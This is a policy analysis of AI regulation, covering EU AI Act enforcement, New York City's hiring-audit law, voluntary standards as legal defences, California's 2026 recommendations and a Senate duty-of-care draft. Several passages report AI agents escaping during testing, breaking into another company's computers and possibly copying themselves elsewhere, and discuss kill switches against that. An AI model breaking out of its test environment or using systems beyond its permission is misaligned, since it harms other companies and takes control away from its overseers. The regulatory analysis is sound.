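The EU AI Act goes further than any of these state laws. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. The developer must then test the model, assess and reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. A code of practice sets out the details, and companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply. The advantage of backing the code with a statute is that companies that refuse to sign, as Meta did, must still comply with the Act.

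The European Commission can demand documents, run its own tests on a model, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw the model. It has been able to use these powers since 2 August 2026, and the agents' escape gave it a reason to do so almost immediately.

OpenAI and Anthropic had both handed over documents voluntarily, but the Commission's AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report described in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the requests cover security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. A company can answer a voluntary request selectively at little risk, but under the Act the Commission can fine it for an incomplete or misleading answer to a formal one. Facebook's privacy order might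 have worked better if a similar rule had covered what the company told PwC.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only requested information and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

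The Act may not apply to either set of break-ins because both happened during testing. It exempts research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market, and some lawyers argue that this exemption covers the incidents. But the Act also requires developers of the most capable models to assess risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as its use. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

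Both readings are defensible. Developers could not do much research if every failed test were a violation, so the exemption makes sense for experiments that stay in the laboratory. It is harder to justify when an experiment leads to a break-in on another company's computers. If the lawyers' reading prevails, the strongest AI law in force will have the same gap around early testing as the White House's voluntary review.

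### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 imposes legal duties backed by fines, which voluntary schemes lack, but most employers in the city seem to have carried on as before. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated hiring tools have had to get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify applicants. Fines start at $500 and rise to as much as $1,500, and each day of use counts separately. An employer that used an unaudited tool every day for a year could owe up to $546,500 (500 + 364 × 1,500).

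The audit compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. If the tool passes 50 of every 100 men and 35 of every 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.70 (35 ÷ 50). American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 requires an employer to publish a low ratio but not to do anything else about it, though publication would help anyone who wanted to sue.

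To test compliance, Lucas Wright, Roxana Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant would (*Null Compliance*, 2024). The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants.

That does not prove that the other 373 employers broke the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a human's. An employer can decide that its recruiters always weigh other factors more heavily, and then it owes no audit and need not tell anyone why. Some employers presumably used no such tool. Outsiders cannot tell an employer that the law does not cover from one that is ignoring it, a condition Wright and colleagues call null compliance.

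Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers with bad results also had a strong reason to conclude that the law did not apply to them. American federal agencies likewise decided for themselves which of their systems were "high-impact".

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mostly on complaints to enforce the law. The New York State Comptroller's audit *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025) found that the department had received two complaints in about two years. Applicants rarely know that software rejected them, and those who tried to complain might not have got through, because the city's helpline misdirected 75% of the auditors' test calls. The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 possible cases.

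So the chance of discovery, p, was close to zero, and the fines hardly mattered. The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints, and employers' lawyers began warning clients to expect stricter enforcement. These changes should improve compliance among employers that the law plainly covers, and repeating the students' count would show by how much. They will have less effect on employers that have decided the law doesn't cover them, unless the city also requires those employers to record and file that decision.

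The state planning laws that reduced toxic releases also left companies free to ignore their own findings, but a factory above a certain size could not decide that it was exempt.

### Voluntary standards as a legal defence

Some legislatures have tried to borrow technical rules instead of writing their own, usually from the AI Risk Management Framework published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. The framework gives organisations a way to identify, measure and manage AI risks, but it is voluntary and has no pass mark.

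In *Incentives or Obligations*, Fryc describes how different states use such standards. Texas offers an affirmative defence, which lets a company avoid liability by proving that it followed NIST's framework or a recognised equivalent. Colorado's original AI law required some companies to follow a framework and gave them a defence if they did, though a later proposal to revise the law dropped the references to outside standards. California and New York ask frontier developers to disclose how they use such standards. Montana requires companies to consider them when AI runs critical infrastructure.

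A defence is cheap to administer and gives companies a reason to act before anything goes wrong. Whether it changes what they do depends on how closely a court examines their claim to it. Suppose a company expects to pay $5 million in penalties over a risky product, and a successful defence would reduce that to $1 million. A serious safety programme costs $3 million, while a consultant will write convincing documents for $300,000. The table shows the company's total expected costs.

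| | Court accepts documents alone | Court examines the work |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $5 million | $5 million |
| Buy the documents | $1.3 million | $5.3 million |
| Run the programme | $4 million | $4 million |

The programme is the company's cheapest choice only if the court examines the work. If the court accepts documents alone, the cheapest choice is to buy them, and the public is no safer than it would be with no defence, when the company would do nothing. The law also deters less, because the risky product now costs the company $1.3 million instead of $5 million. Waldman worried that courts would accept privacy paperwork in the same way. Texas limits the problem a little by offering its defence to companies that discover a violation themselves, for instance through an internal review. This defence resembles the EPA's discount for companies that confessed, except that the EPA also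 required them to fix the violation within 60 days.

Voluntary standards can matter in court even where no statute mentions them. Fryc explains that judges in negligence cases often treat industry standards as evidence of what a careful company would do. Courts have still awarded punitive damages against manufacturers that met industry standards but knew about a remaining danger and failed to fix it, or resisted a safer design to save money. Under those cases, a frontier developer whose own staff had warned about a weak test environment would have trouble defending itself by showing that it met industry standards.

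A pending New York bill would let the state's attorney general decide which standards count toward compliance. Most of the other measures don't specify the standards, which encourages companies to look for the easiest framework, as factories in Gujarat looked for the easiest auditors.

### The case for waiting

Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, has made the best-known argument against relying on statutes. His *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (Carnegie Council, 2021) argues that AI affects society faster than governments can legislate. People who insisted around 2006 that only binding law could govern nanotechnology were still waiting for a US law 15 years later. Soft law can at least be in place in the meantime. Legislatures that do act often do so before anyone understands the problem, and the laws they pass are then hard to change.

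Marchant also responds to the complaint that soft law lacks force by arguing that journals and insurers can help enforce it. Leading journals refuse to publish stem cell research that does not follow agreed standards, which has given scientists a powerful reason to follow them. Insurers can refuse to cover companies that ignore a guideline.

These are good examples, and they fit the record of self-regulation elsewhere. The schemes that worked usually had an outside party that could penalise non-compliance, such as Ford for its suppliers or the insurer for the nuclear industry. But Marchant concedes that most AI soft-law programmes have no such mechanism, and that guidelines are harder to sustain when following them would hurt profits. A safety test hurts profits when it delays a frontier model.

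Soft law can also be slow. American bank regulators left their guidance on models unchanged for 15 years, and their 2026 replacement does not cover generative AI. The group that was supposed to define Do Not Track argued for years and then closed. Legislatures have moved faster on AI than they did on nanotechnology, and California's SB 53 was in force before OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face.

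SB 53 was in force and did not cover the incident, which is better evidence for Marchant's argument than anything about nanotechnology. But Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Newsom should have signed SB 1047, the broader bill he vetoed in 2024. That bill made a model acting on its own a reportable incident if this increased the risk of serious harm, so it might have covered the break-in. The legislature had foreseen this kind of event a year before SB 53 passed, and the governor chose a narrower law. Some of the gap in coverage therefore came from politics rather than the speed of the technology.

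#### Thresholds that go out of date

Newsom gave a version of the pacing argument when he vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. He objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost, when a smaller model might be just as dangerous.

A simple calculation supports his argument. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year, an ability that takes 10^26 calculations today would take about 4 × 10^24 in three years (10^26 ÷ 27), well below both California's threshold and the EU's. A law with a fixed number would still cover the newest, largest models, but not models trained with less computing that could do what today's largest models do.

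A legislature can plan for its definitions becoming outdated. SB 53 tells a state department to review the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and recommend changes, which take effect only if the legislature adopts them. The EU Act is more flexible, since the Commission can change the threshold and can add a particular model that falls below it. Both methods are slower than editing a company policy, but a company can loosen its policy as well as tighten it.

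#### Cost and fifty sets of rules

Statutory duties impose compliance costs. The GDPR made data more expensive for European companies and, at least for a while, favoured large suppliers over small ones. A badly designed law would hurt a small AI company with one lawyer more than it would hurt Google.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act deal with this by exempting small companies from their main duties. That is sensible for reports and frameworks, but it assumes that small companies build less dangerous models, which the arithmetic above gives some reason to doubt. An exemption can also cost companies more than it saves them, as seems to have happened when small American companies were exempted from the outside audit of their internal controls.

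Fragmentation is a harder objection to answer. According to Fryc, the same NIST framework can be a legal defense in Texas, something to disclose in California and a requirement for some companies in Montana. A developer could spend a lot on lawyers without making any model safer. On frontier AI, though, the states have mostly copied one another, and New York rewrote its bill to match California's. State data breach laws also differed, yet chief privacy officers credited them with getting boards to take security seriously. Complying with fifty versions of a duty to report a security breach would be a nuisance, but most of the work would be the same in every state.

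#### The EU's postponed duties

The strongest evidence for waiting comes from the EU's own rules for high-risk systems, such as those that decide who gets a job or a welfare benefit. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the technical standards setting out how companies could comply were late, and in July the EU postponed the duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). If the benefits agency were in Europe, it would not have to send anyone its impact assessment for at least another year.

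Critics of early legislation predict this kind of failure. The EU set a date for rules that nobody could yet follow in detail, and companies that prepared on time spent money earlier than they needed to. Some may now reasonably wait to see whether the new dates hold.

But the postponement did not affect the duties on general-purpose models, which the Commission began enforcing on schedule about a week later. Those duties had a finished code of practice, so the lesson may be to have the standards ready before the deadline. The EU also had to pass an amendment in public to delay its rules, over the objections of campaigners, whereas Anthropic needed only to issue a new version of its policy.

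Governments face what Ziosi calls an evidence dilemma, in which acting early may entrench bad rules and acting late may leave people exposed to serious harm. A law that mainly requires disclosure is a good choice here because it is useful whether the risks turn out to be large or small. That argument supports early reporting duties much more than early technical limits. It also means the definition of a reportable incident should be broad, since a government that hears only about catastrophes will learn about them too late.

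### California's November 2026 recommendations

Newsom has since moved towards the kind of law he rejected. Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act* notes that SB 53 left out the "kill switch" and third-party audits found in earlier proposals. Kuang's *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026) reports that in September 2026, after the agents' escapes, Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules and revived the idea of a kill switch.

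The resulting recommendations came out on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, instead of leaving each to write its own. Companies would need independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. They would also have to report more incidents and have a verified way to shut down their models. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its successor without human input.

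Several of these changes would fix known faults. Wider reporting could cover a break-in that injured nobody, and testing during development would cover the stage at which the agents escaped. State standards would give the auditors California plans to register from 2029 criteria to audit against. The effect of the testing will depend heavily on who chooses and pays the testers.

The shutdown power is harder to judge. It would help most with a model that a company runs on its own computers, but would do little about a model whose weights are already on thousands of other people's machines, or an agent that has copied itself elsewhere. It also depends on fast reporting, because an official who can order a shutdown needs to hear about the emergency within hours. The cap on self-improvement would need a measure of how much of the research an AI is doing, and companies would supply most of the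 data for that.

All this needs legislation. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly after taking office in January, according to *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (Newsroom America, 2026).

### The Senate's duty-of-care draft

Congress could overrule much of this. In September 2026, senators including Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would give developers of the most advanced models a "duty of care" (Rozen, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, 2026). Companies would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. The commerce secretary might also be able to demand proof that a developer was taking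 reasonable steps (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026).

A duty of care avoids the problem of outdated thresholds, because what counts as reasonable can change as the technology does. It is also vague, and companies have some reason to complain about that. But the FTC's powers were vague too, and chief privacy officers thought this made their companies more careful. Still, nobody knows what the duty requires until a court decides, which may not happen until after a disaster. In deciding, judges would probably look at what other developers do, which gives six or seven companies a lot of influence over the standard they have to meet.

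The power to block a release would be weaker than a licence, because the government would have to find the danger itself and then defend its decision in court. It would need good evidence to do that, as Germany's bank supervisors discovered with their power to reject banks' models. The most important argument in the talks was therefore over who runs the tests, which Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes as the main fight over the unpublished draft. Senator Maria Cantwell wanted scientists at the national laboratories to test the most powerful models for their use in cyberattacks and weapons. If developers ran the tests themselves, the government might have no independent evidence to justify blocking a model.

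In return, the bill would stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain risks, such as the use of AI to design nuclear or biological weapons. Companies want this because it would give them one set of rules. A House draft by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would have overridden state laws for three years, and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

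The Senate talks stalled before the November elections, but other proposals remain. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) describes a bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal for a federal programme to assess AI systems, and a House bill that would require a kill switch. In October Cantwell published a framework for catastrophic risks, and a House Democrat proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers (Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* covers both). President Trump has dismissed warnings about AI destroying humanity as a hoax, so he might veto any of these bills if Congress passes them.

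Newsom wants Congress to treat California's rules as a minimum that states can exceed, while the Senate draft would bar states from going beyond federal law on the risks it covers. That limit on states is a fair exchange if the federal government tests models itself and has the staff to act on the results. If the law overrides state rules before federal testing begins, developers would immediately have one set of rules, but the public could wait years for anyone to enforce them.
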